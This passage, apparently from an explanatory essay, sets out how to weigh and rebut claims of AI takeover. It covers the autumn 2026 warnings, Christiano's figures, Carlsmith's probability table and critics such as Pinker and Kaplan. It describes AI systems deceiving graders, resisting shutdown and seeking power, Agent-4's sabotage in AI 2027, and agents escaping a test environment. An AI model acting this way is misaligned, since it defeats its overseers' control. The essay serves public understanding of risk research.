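# How to respond to public claims that AI will lead to robot takeover

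## What people mean when they say AI will take over

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. The idea has long appeared in fiction, and scientists have debated it seriously since at least the 1990s. A takeover claim is a public statement that such an event is possible, likely or nearly certain. A rebuttal is a public reply that tries to show that the claim is false, unsupported, overconfident or misleading.

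### The warnings of autumn 2026

On Tuesday 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and explained why in a thread on X. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe that it "could kill us all by the ...". VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, collected posts that current employees wrote that night. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research into making AI systems do what people intend), wrote that Coxon was correct and that he put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Samuel Marks, who leads another of the company's safety teams, added that more senior employees were generally more worried.

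Coxon's sentence reports what other people believe, and the number is Hubinger's. Both men were talking about future AI, not the chatbots of 2026. In his full post, which TheWrap printed in *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026), Hubinger calls the risk from present models low and places the danger in superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans in nearly every intellectual task. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, Coxon similarly told CNN that current models might do serious damage by hacking but are not clever enough to outsmart humanity. A reply that shows why today's Claude or ChatGPT could not kill everyone therefore doesn't address what either man said.

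The thread drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. The Information headlined its story *Why An Anthropic Researcher's Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire*, although the most widely shared sentence doesn't mention robots. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that dozens of members of Congress called for action. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session, and Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. The Republican leadership showed little urgency. One senior Democrat, speaking anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who bring extreme predictions to Congress usually lose credibility. President Trump said that he had no concerns about extinction and worried about losing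 the AI race to China, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, *US lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn*.

Two months later, Paul Christiano made a more specific claim. Christiano helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training technique that made modern chatbots possible, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. On 9 November, in the first of his three Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he said that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He qualified this in the transcript published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). He has no quantitative model, and he says any figure expresses someone's subjective opinion. He puts the odds of a takeover at something like a coin flip if developers build AI by the fastest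 and easiest route. He hopes for much better odds because he does not expect them to take that route, but he thinks the risk remains exceptionally high even with realistic policy.

Shortening this to "OpenAI board member says 50%" drops the condition and so changes the claim. In September, Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* had put the risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control, all things considered, at 4% over one year and 15% over three. Whether 15% is "high" depends on the harm. An engineer who gave a bridge a 15% chance of falling would close it. A third figure circulated after a podcast later in November. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi, 2026) quotes the host's summary that there is a 1 in 3 chance, absent any slowdown, of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year.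 This forecast is about what AI could do and doesn't cover whether AI would overthrow the government.

### The vocabulary

Superintelligence has no agreed test, and people disagree about how near it is. The usual account of how it might arrive is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build even better ones. Hubinger said he was afraid of this process.

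An AI agent is a program that works towards a goal over many steps by running code, using websites and sending messages, whereas a simple chatbot only answers. Singal's *Will AI Kill You?* describes programmers who now mostly supervise agents, and agents that create their own subagents, in an arrangement rather like a company. Agents matter to the dispute because they act on the world without a person approving each step. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

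Misalignment means that an AI system pursues ends its developers or users did not intend, which it can do without malice. The standard illustration comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and was retold by Gulf News in *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end*. Someone tells an immensely capable AI to make as many paper clips as possible, and it converts the Earth into paper clip factories, including the people, because they are in the way. Bostrom offered this as a thought experiment about badly chosen goals, not as a prediction.

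P(doom), pronounced "pee-doom", is a person's own estimate, rather than a measurement, of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) notes that some speakers mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99%. Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer, says 10% to 20% and adds that anyone who gives such numbers is "just making a wild guess". Before disputing someone's p(doom), it helps to ask which event they have in mind, by what date, and whether the figure assumes that governments do nothing.

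### Robots, speed and extinction

Christiano defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots" on Earth as humans do now, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. AI systems would not need bodies to meet this definition. The image of a robot army comes from fiction. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", ends in a revolt of manufactured workers, and *The Terminator* (1984) established the image for later audiences.

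Most serious claims concern software that acts through networks, money and people. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that the most damaging humans in history got their way by persuading others to act for them, not by being the strongest. He says an AI with internet access could spread copies of itself, raise money through blackmail or cyberattacks, and persuade people on a large scale. In a CNN story carried by Scripps News, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project imagines an AI that tricks a human into building and releasing a virus.

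Robots are still one possible tool for an AI takeover. In the same story, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), worries about robots that can build factories and power plants, since an AI that controlled them would no longer depend on human labour. Christiano's list of dangers in BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) includes commandeered robots, cyberattacks, manipulation campaigns and new weapons. Replying that "there is no robot army" rebuts only the film scenario. The reply "it's only software, it can't touch us" is also inadequate, because people would carry out the AI's instructions.

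Claims also differ about speed. In 2023, Futurism's *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse* contrasted Christiano's view with that of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the co-founder of MIRI and the best-known pessimist in the field. Christiano expected change to accelerate over something like a year, with AI already at work throughout ordinary life before it turned on people, rather than an AI that suddenly appears and kills everyone. This counted as the gradual view, though few people outside the field would call a year gradual. Others use "gradual takeover" for something much slower, in which companies and governments hand one decision after another to machines because the machines do the job better, until people can no longer take the decisions back. That version doesn't require a revolt. The difference matters when replying that we would notice in time, because a sudden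 takeover might give no warning, while a slow one might give plenty of warning to people who by then depend on the systems too much to switch them off.

Finally, takeover and extinction could each happen without the other. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover or soon after it, but he counts a takeover as the end of human self-determination even if everyone lives. A government or a terrorist group might also use AI to design a weapon that kills everyone while humans are still in charge. Coxon, Hubinger and Marks spoke of extinction, while Christiano spoke of takeover in Toronto, so their figures do not measure the same thing. Christiano's best-known earlier figure, quoted in Fortune's *AI has a '10 or 20% chance' of conquering humanity* (2023), is the chance of a takeover in which many or most humans die.

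### Three strengths of claim

Marks wrote that extinction or similarly bad outcomes "could happen in the next few years", which is a claim of possibility. Soares made a claim of likelihood when he told CNN that the death of literally everyone on the planet is, he thinks, "the most likely outcome". Yudkowsky told a TED audience that if humanity really tries to build superintelligence as things stand, "we are all going to die" (*A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*). His claim is close to certain, but it is conditional on humanity making that attempt.

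Hubinger put the chance of catastrophe at "more than 10%" and Christiano put it at 15%. Both meant that catastrophe is possible and that this much risk is intolerable. Neither said it was more likely than not. When Larsen said "It's going to happen" in the CNN story, he was answering a question about whether the current path leads to superintelligence, but the quotation can sound like a prediction of catastrophe.

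The three strengths of claim call for different replies. To rebut the claim that AI takeover is possible, one has to show that it cannot happen or that its chance is too small to matter. Few people attempt this. Prakash Narayanan, a technology commentator, does so in Shapira, *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, where he tells the host that his probability is "literally zero" because no single AI could take control of the future in a market of many competing AIs. Most responders would do better to grant that takeover is possible, which concedes little because a great many bad things are possible, and then discuss how probable it is and what precautions it would justify.

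Someone who claims that an AI takeover is likely owes reasons, and the person replying can look for the weakest one. They can accept that a takeover is possible, and even that the speaker has identified a real technical problem, and still deny that the argument shows the probability is above 50%.

The claim of near-certainty is the easiest of the three to weaken, because one credible way for things to turn out well is enough. But weakening it doesn't refute the other two. Public arguments often go in circles because a critic refutes "we are all going to die", a defender replies that it *could* happen, and each thinks the other has lost. It helps to agree at the start which of the three claims is being discussed. It also helps to ask whether the other person expects superintelligence to be built soon, because they may accept that it would be fatal but deny that anyone is about to build it.

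### Earlier claims

Claims that machines will take over predate chatbots. In 1997 the British cyberneticist Kevin Warwick published *March of the Machines*, which argued that a machine takeover was all but inevitable, because machines would become more intelligent than people and commercial and military competition would push people to give them ever more autonomy. The publisher's blurb promised robots with the brain power of cats within five years, and robots more intelligent than humans in ten to fifty. The five-year prediction failed. Reviewers gave answers that are still in use: John Durant wrote in the *New Statesman* that computers are expressions of human power, since we use them and they do not use us, and two Russian physiologists, Medvedev and Aldasheva, replied in 2000 that people could always turn other machines against the rebels. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) made a different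 argument, that a machine needs no human-like lust for power to seek it, because power is useful for reaching almost any goal, even making paper clips.

The claims moved into politics in 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. In March, more than a thousand technologists, including Elon Musk, signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4. In May, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Signatories had to agree only that the risk exists and deserves attention, which is one reason so many people could sign. In 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares made a much stronger claim in their bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*,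 whose title states its thesis.

### Possible verdicts

Someone responding to one of these claims may judge it false, unsupported, untestable, overconfident or correct. Narayanan holds that the claim is false. A claim is unsupported if the reasons offered do not establish it, though it may still be true. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher at SentinelOne, told Gulf News that the arguments for doomsday "don't really hold water". Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, suggests in the CNN story that the claim is untestable. She says scientific claims have to be open to disproof, and that they come to resemble religious arguments when they are not. An overconfident claim has some basis but includes a number or date that the evidence does not support. Hubinger said Coxon's claim was correct. Each judgment applies to a particular claim, including its strength, date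 and conditions, so someone can consistently judge "possible within ten years" correct and "nearly certain" overconfident.

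## The argument that takeover is likely

People who think an AI takeover is likely, and not merely possible, usually rely on some version of these six premises:

1. People will build AI that is more capable than humans.
2. This AI will pursue goals.
3. Training does not reliably produce the goals that developers intend.
4. Most goals give an AI system reasons to gain power and resist shutdown.
5. An AI system of this kind could win against humanity.
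6. Humanity gets no second attempt after a failure.

If the first five premises are true, takeover is the expected result unless people stop building. The sixth explains why trial and error, which made air travel safe, would not help. No premise mentions consciousness or hatred of humans. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that the familiar story of a machine that becomes conscious and turns on its makers adds assumptions that the danger doesn't require.

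Yudkowsky and Soares wrote the popular version of the argument, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022) shows how ordinary training methods could produce a system that seizes control. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, her colleague at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, put a probability on each step of the argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021).

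### More capable than humans, and pursuing goals

The case for the first premise starts with the physical limits of the human brain. The brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts. Carlsmith notes that its neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer chip can run at two billion cycles a second. It would be a strange coincidence if nothing could be more intelligent than a brain with these limits.

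This shows that superhuman AI is possible, but not that it is near. To estimate when it will arrive, proponents rely on trends. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that the computing power used in notable training runs has grown about 4.5 times a year since 2010, while better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result about threefold each year. Together, these amount to more than a tenfold gain every year. They see a serious chance of AI far smarter than humans within a decade, and they expect progress to speed up once AI can do research. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) is less specific about the date. MIRI's researchers would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away.

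The thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, whose title begins with "if", would be the same whether somebody built superintelligence in 2028 or 2060. Evidence that superintelligence is far off would make the danger less urgent but wouldn't refute the book.

The second premise uses "goal" in a minimal sense. For Carlsmith, a system pursues objectives if it makes and carries out plans based on a model of the world, whether or not it feels anything. Companies have a commercial reason to build such systems, because customers would rather hand over a whole project than dictate every step. MIRI gives what it considers a deeper reason, that solving problems over a long time horizon is essentially the same as behaving in a goal-oriented way. A system that runs a year-long research project has to keep to an aim, notice obstacles and get around them.

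Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a test of OpenAI's o1 model, recounted in AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). Testers asked o1 to retrieve files by breaking into computer systems, but they had forgotten to start one of the servers. The model found an open port, started the server itself and finished the task, although nobody had trained it to do that. Carlsmith leaves room for doubt, since collections of specialised tools, none of which plans very far ahead, might do most of the work people want done.

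### Goals that nobody intended

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with any final goal (a goal pursued for its own sake, not as a means to something else). It is his answer to the common first reaction that a truly intelligent machine would know better than to turn the Earth into paper clips. Carlsmith gives the example of suicide chess, in which each player tries to lose. A program built for this game gets better at losing as it becomes more intelligent, and it doesn't conclude that it ought to win, even if it learns what people mean by "ought".

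People on both sides tend to read too much into the orthogonality thesis. It concerns only what is possible; Carlsmith, crediting the philosopher David Chalmers, notes that intelligence and particular goals might still be strongly correlated in practice. The thesis removes one reason not to worry, but proponents need a separate argument that AI systems will in fact have bad goals. They base that argument on how developers train the systems.

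Engineers train a modern AI system rather than writing goals into it. They start with billions of random numbers, called weights, and an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts each one slightly to make the right output more probable. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to growing a plant, which a gardener can do without understanding photosynthesis. They think engineers know even less about how the weights produce behaviour than biologists know about how DNA does.

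Their central analogy is with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food, and it gave them a taste for sugar rather than a desire for calories as such. That taste led people to energy-rich food until they learned to make sucralose, a sweetener without calories. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that a small gap between what people pursued and what had helped them survive became a big one once they could invent Oreos and Doritos. An AI system that learned to win people's approval might likewise behave well while it was weak, and later discover that drugging people wins more approval. The analogy is imperfect because nobody steered evolution, whereas developers choose the training tasks, test the result and try again if they dislike it. Carlsmith grants this but still finds the comparison sobering.

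Cotra bases her argument on what the usual training method rewards, so it does not depend on the analogy. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, people or automatic tests score the attempts, and the procedure strengthens whatever led to high scores. Cotra imagines a company, Magma, that trains a model called Alex to do everything a scientist can do at a computer. Magma wants Alex to be honest and obedient, but the score depends on what the graders believe, and graders make mistakes. Whenever they are wrong and Alex knows it, honesty lowers its score. As an example, she imagines the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. If Alex worked out that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would score better by hiding or fudging the discovery.

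A model good enough to do frontier science would also understand that it is being trained, and roughly how its graders think. Cotra expects it to settle on a strategy she calls "playing the training game", in which it makes its behaviour look as good as possible to the graders and knowingly disregards what they intended wherever that gets a higher score.

The obvious remedies change how Alex would play the training game, but they still reward playing it. If Magma hires more careful graders, Alex has to mislead those graders to get a high score. If Magma sets up tempting situations and punishes Alex for lying in them, Alex has to recognise those situations. Honesty can at best score as well as playing the game, and only if the training contains no case in which Alex could see that lying would raise its score.

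If Cotra is right, good behaviour in training is weak evidence of good goals. A model that cared about people, one that cared about its score and one with some incomprehensible aim would all behave well in the laboratory if each understood that doing so was in its interest. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* argues more generally that behaviour leaves many features of a goal undetermined. Cotra concedes that a wish to help is more likely than a random goal, because it would have earned points early in training. But a drive to finish tasks quickly would have earned points too, and she sees no reason to expect the wish to help to prevail.

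### Power as a means

The fourth premise builds on Bostrom's point that power is useful for reaching almost any goal. The premise, usually called instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different goals have the same reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) notes that humanity is using the resources such an agent would want. A system also cannot finish its task if people switch it off, and it will no longer pursue its old goals if they rewrite them. Most goals would therefore give it a reason to mislead its operators and resist their corrections.

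Yudkowsky and Soares compare humanity's position to that of orangutans, whose forests people clear for the land, without ill will. Carlsmith contrasts the danger with an ordinary industrial disaster such as nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread and can't plan around the people trying to contain it.

Cotra tests the premise by asking what might motivate Alex once Magma has deployed it. If it cares about the number recorded as its score, it would do best to seize the computer that stores the number. If it cares about particular people entering a high number, it could take them hostage. If it cares about people believing that it does good work, it could control everything they see. If training left it with quite different motives, those would also be safer without humans who can retrain it at will. She doubts that the moral scruples that hold back most people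 would hold back Alex, because few humans would accept complete control by another group that didn't share their values.

Cotra expects an AI system to attempt a takeover only when the attempt offers more expected reward than continued obedience, which may not be at the first opportunity. Suppose that obedience earns Alex 80% of the maximum possible reward, a successful takeover would earn all of it, and a failed one would earn nothing. The attempt then offers more expected reward only if its chance of success is above 80%. If obedience earned 99%, the chance would have to be above 99%. So the premise is strongest for systems with open-ended aims that human control frustrates, and weakest for systems that people can satisfy almost completely. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that although power can be useful to a system, it doesn't follow that every capable AI must seek it.

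### Why humans would lose, and only once

An AI system can take over only if people have put it in a position to act, which raises the question of why they would do that with a system they can't trust. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a philosophers' review of the arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) treat this as a step that needs its own defence. Cotra's answer is that the system will look safe, because training will have removed all the misbehaviour that anyone can see. Carlsmith adds that competition gives developers a reason to deploy unsafe systems, just as a firm that can make only flammable tables has a reason to make them if people want tables. He expects the less responsible developers to deploy such systems first and the others to feel pressure to follow.

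Yudkowsky and Soares think that even AI at the level of a "moderately genius human" would win against humanity. It could copy itself almost at once, while a human adult takes about twenty years to produce. The copies would think faster than people, work without rest and share a goal. At first the AI could get people to act for it, and later it could use infrastructure and machinery. They note that @Truth_Terminal, a language model with an account on X, came to hold more than $50 million in cryptocurrency after it asked its audience for money to rent a server.

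In Cotra's story, humans lose control before any conflict starts. Magma runs hundreds of thousands or millions of copies of Alex, which do research that makes further copies cheaper and better. The company's staff become like someone from 1700 watching a sped-up film of history since then. They can see whether profits are rising, but they cannot judge the decisions behind them.

A popular short argument for the same conclusion is that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent. Carlsmith finds it suggestive but "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled the fate of mice. Humans got their power from culture, technology and large numbers as well as intelligence, so proponents have to show that AI would have equivalents. They try to do this with the points about copying and speed.

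The last premise, that there would be no second attempt, rests on a problem with testing. Developers can safely test how a system behaves when it has no chance of taking over, but the only way to test how it behaves when it has a real chance is to give it one. If it did take over, the developers would no longer be in a position to learn from the failure and try again.

Smaller failures might come first and serve as warnings, but Cotra fears that companies would learn the wrong lesson from them. In her scenario, if the company Magma catches its AI, Alex, misbehaving, the easiest response is to penalise the behaviour and continue. That teaches Alex to avoid whatever humans can detect and punish, which might make it harmless but might just as easily lead it to wait until it can misbehave without being caught. Carlsmith is more hopeful about warnings, and this affects his probability estimates.

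### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith divides the argument differently. His premises concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power (such as science, strategy or persuasion), that make and execute plans, and that understand what gaining power over people would achieve. He asked whether such systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning a drastic and lasting loss of humanity's potential. The last column below, which is not his, gives the final result if each premise alone is treated as certain and his other figures are unchanged.

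| Premise, assuming those above it | His probability | What could make it false | Result if certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | AI progress is slower than he expects | 7.9% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Specialised tools do the work instead | 6.4% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Training and testing remove most of the problem | 12.8% |
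| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Earlier accidents prompt an adequate response | 7.9% |
| The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 40% | People regain control after the first disasters | 12.8% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | The AI systems create a valuable future themselves | 5.4% |

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%. Multiplying is valid even though the premises are not independent, because each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. He gave only the new total. Doubling either of the 40% figures would produce it.

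Those two figures affect the result most. Treating both the arrival of such systems and the incentive to build them as certain raises the total only to 9.9%. Keeping Carlsmith's first two numbers, but putting the chance that safe systems are much harder to build at 80% and the chance that a trillion-dollar disaster would grow into full disempowerment at 80%, raises it to about 21%. If the first two premises are also certain, the total is 40%. Lowering only the chance that safe systems are much harder to build, from Carlsmith's 40% to 5%, reduces the total to about 0.6%. A debate about how soon superhuman AI will arrive may therefore change the answer very little, at least over a horizon as long as Carlsmith's.

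For catastrophe to be more likely than not, Carlsmith's six premises would need to average about 89% each. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" if governments do not respond aggressively and soon, which would require an average above 98%. The comparison is rough, because MIRI assumes weak policy while Carlsmith allows for people responding more sensibly. Still, MIRI's researchers must either regard almost every premise as close to certain or reject Carlsmith's way of dividing the argument.

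Yudkowsky does reject it. He calls multiplying many cautious estimates the multiple stage fallacy, because people hesitate to assign any step a very high probability and so get a total that is too low. To address this worry, Carlsmith redid the calculation with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He says the figure is a lower bound, since catastrophe could happen even if one of his premises is false, and that it should be treated as tentative. Low and high inputs gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

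### One story and many routes

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) turns the premises into a month-by-month story. Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and the group tested its ideas in about 25 tabletop exercises. In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses its own models to automate AI research. By September 2027 it has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human, and runs 300,000 copies of it at about 50 times human speed. Agent-4's training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks and could check honesty only in a narrow range of cases, so Agent-4 treats honesty as a constraint to follow only when it has to.

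OpenBrain's researchers find that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves some of its safety work, which suggests the model has been spending effort on sabotage. Their memo leaks and causes an uproar, but a Chinese rival is only two months behind, and a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using the model. The story's two endings split at this point.

In the race ending, quick fixes make the warning signs disappear, and Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain. Agent-5 gains power without a coup, because its advice is so good that officials keep giving it more authority. During 2028 it persuades the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, while China's AI persuades Beijing of the same about America. Both countries set up special zones where AI-directed factories are producing a million robots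 a month by the end of the year. In 2029 the two AIs negotiate a peace, guaranteed by a jointly designed successor that is secretly loyal to them. In mid-2030 people are in the way of this successor's expansion, so it releases biological weapons that kill most of them within hours, and drones hunt down the survivors.

Robots appear late in this version, and they are there because governments ordered them. AI 2027 says people probably lost their last plausible chance of control in December 2027, two and a half years before anyone dies. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain returns to a less capable model and works with outside researchers to build systems whose reasoning people can read. Humans keep control, but a small committee holds most of it, and AI 2027's own summary lists this concentration of power among the dangers. The authors call the scenario one of many possible futures. They named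 2027 as the single most likely year for human-level general AI, not as a deadline.

A story with this many details is almost certainly wrong somewhere, but proponents say that this doesn't matter. Yudkowsky and Soares make a comparison to playing against Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. Nobody can predict its moves without playing as well as it does, but anyone can predict that it will win. They call the path a "hard call" and the outcome an "easy call". MIRI adds that not knowing the details doesn't make good and bad outcomes equally likely, because most of the world states a superintelligence might aim for would not support human life.

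The AI 2027 team has accordingly varied its plot. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) replaces AI 2027's single dominant company with three, two of which start only a month behind the leader. On this view, a critic who shows that the bioweapon wouldn't work has ruled out one route to takeover, but the system could still use persuasion, economic dependence or a method nobody has thought of.

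How much the number of routes raises the chance of takeover depends on whether the routes can fail separately. Five independent routes with a 10% chance each would give a 41% chance that at least one succeeds. But every route in which AI systems themselves seize control requires a system with goals its developers did not intend and a reason to act against those developers. If developers learned to instil the goals they want, all of those routes would close together. The many-routes argument is therefore a good answer to objections about method, such as doubts about a particular weapon, but it doesn't answer objections about goals. Sienicki and Sienicki, who describe several distinct pathways to catastrophe and decline to give a probability, say that each step needs its own argument and that evidence for one step doesn't support the rest.

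### Where proponents are least sure

Proponents differ most over how hard it is to give AI the intended goals. Yudkowsky and Soares think that current methods will almost certainly fail. Carlsmith puts the probability of his version of the premise that this is hard at 40%. He is unsure how often a model would really pretend to be safe, given that people will be looking for it, and he finds it plausible that training hard against visible power-seeking would help a lot. AI 2027 reports "a lot of uncertainty" about what goals early general AI would have and describes its account of Agent-4's mind as best-guess speculation.

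The other weak point is how people would respond once things started to go wrong. Cotra's conclusion that a takeover is more likely than not depends on three assumptions: companies race ahead, they take only the most basic precautions, and the standard training method scales up to transformative AI. She adopted the two assumptions about companies to see where they lead, not because she believed them, and she isn't confident even in the conditional claim. People who quote her as predicting doom leave out the condition, as they do when they quote Christiano's coin flip. Carlsmith expects a good number of warnings before any trillion-dollar disaster, and doubts that such a disaster would necessarily grow into total defeat.

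He also has two doubts that aren't tied to any single premise. The argument feels to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he thinks such visions are generally wrong. And the people he discusses it with are mostly friends and colleagues who already share his concern. Yudkowsky and Soares express uncertainty only about dates and methods, and reviewers have objected that they should have been less certain about other parts of the argument. Lawfare says the book leaves open, among other questions, how difficult alignment is and whether a misaligned AI would actually win. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* finds two unstated premises in the book.

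## The argument that takeover will not happen

Critics who call takeover claims false mostly argue that intelligence is not a quantity that can grow without limit, that it does not bring a wish to dominate, that physical constraints would hinder an AI system, or that institutions will keep people in charge. If any of these arguments is right, at least one of the six premises is false or much less probable. But few critics think takeover is impossible, even when they sound as if they do.

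Jerry Kaplan earned one of the first doctorates in AI in 1979, founded several technology companies and now teaches at Stanford. In *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026), he calls the public's fear that machines will come alive, realise that people are exploiting them and rise up "complete and absolute nonsense". In an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, he said he could not categorically rule out that AI would wipe out humanity, but considered the danger about as likely as aliens landing tomorrow.

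Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, says in Shapira's *AI Will Take Our Jobs But SPARE Our Lives* that people would have to be "incredible idiots" to let technology get that far. He calls the outcome very unlikely but does not rule it out, and he signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. The philosopher Nicholas Agar, in *Don't worry about superintelligence*, likewise grants that his arguments do not reduce the threat to zero.

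Prakash Narayanan, the commentator who does put his p(doom) at zero, uses a narrow definition of doom. He told Shapira that there is a 5% chance that every human body will have been discarded for a silicon substrate by 2050. Someone who counts that as the end of humanity could agree with all his predictions and report a p(doom) of 5%.

### Whether intelligence is one quantity

The fullest exchange on this point took place in the autumn of 2026 between Steven Pinker, a cognitive psychologist at Harvard, and Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who helped write AI 2027. Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined and instead explained his doubts about AI doom in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), where he stood by his view that most such scenarios, beginning with the paper clip story, are "preposterous". In November he published a much longer essay, *Will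 We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), which opens with the extermination scene from AI 2027 and notes that Alexander has put the chance of human extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three.

Pinker's first argument is that the pessimists have an underdeveloped idea of intelligence. They treat it as an amount of power, on a scale that runs from animals through dull and clever humans to AI and then to an all-knowing superintelligence. He thinks of an intelligent system as a mechanism that solves some problems well and not others. He adds that any such system is limited by its knowledge of the world, which it can gain only by observation and experiment. A critic could accept either objection without the other.

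Scott Alexander replied that he needs only an ordinary comparison, in which GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, a later model will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and at some point a model will be more intelligent than people. To show that this comparison is meaningful, he notes that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists summarize with a single number called *g*, or general intelligence. Researchers have found a similar general factor in rats and primates, and something like it in birds. For language models, Alexander cites Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that one factor explains about 80% of the variation in scores on benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) that range from grammar and trivia to software engineering. The research group Epoch AI publishes an index of AI capabilities based on much the same idea.

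This is good evidence against the claim that AI abilities are unrelated tricks, but weaker evidence that they all come from one underlying factor. Developers have improved their models mainly by adding computing power and data, so one would expect the scores to rise together in any case. The 80% figure also describes how models differ from one another, not how they compare with humans. A model could beat all its predecessors at everything and still be worse than people at something important.

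Alexander accepts that AI abilities are "spiky", meaning that today's systems surpass people at many tasks but lag behind at others. He expects this to be temporary, because a system that keeps improving will eventually pass the human level even at the things it does worst. That conclusion requires every ability that matters for takeover to keep improving past the human level. If one of them stalled below it, such as the ability to carry out a long plan while people are trying to stop it, the system could be far ahead in mathematics and programming and still fail to take over.

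Alexander agrees that progress will level off, but says nobody has a compelling argument that it will do so at or just below human ability. Critics who predicted a specific limit have often been wrong. In 2022 Alexander, Pinker and others were arguing about models that could not reliably add one trophy to the two already on a table. In 2026 an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven most famous open problems in mathematics. A more durable version of the objection does not depend on AI's current weaknesses. Stephen Casper, an AI governance researcher, discusses it in Shapira's *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*, where one of the cruxes is that the ceiling on intelligence might not be very high. If the best possible strategist is only slightly better than the best human one, an AI at the ceiling would have little advantage in strategy, though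 it would still have the advantages of speed and numbers.

Alexander's other answer is that a word can be vague in close cases and still be clear in extreme ones. He illustrates this with a joke paper that Garfinkel and colleagues published in 2017. *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* argues that no machine can ever be larger than a human. Its reasoning is that size is not one quantity, since some people are tall and thin while others are short and fat, and a snake can be very long without being tall, so calling a machine simply "bigger" than a person is naive. Yet a cruise ship is bigger than a person.

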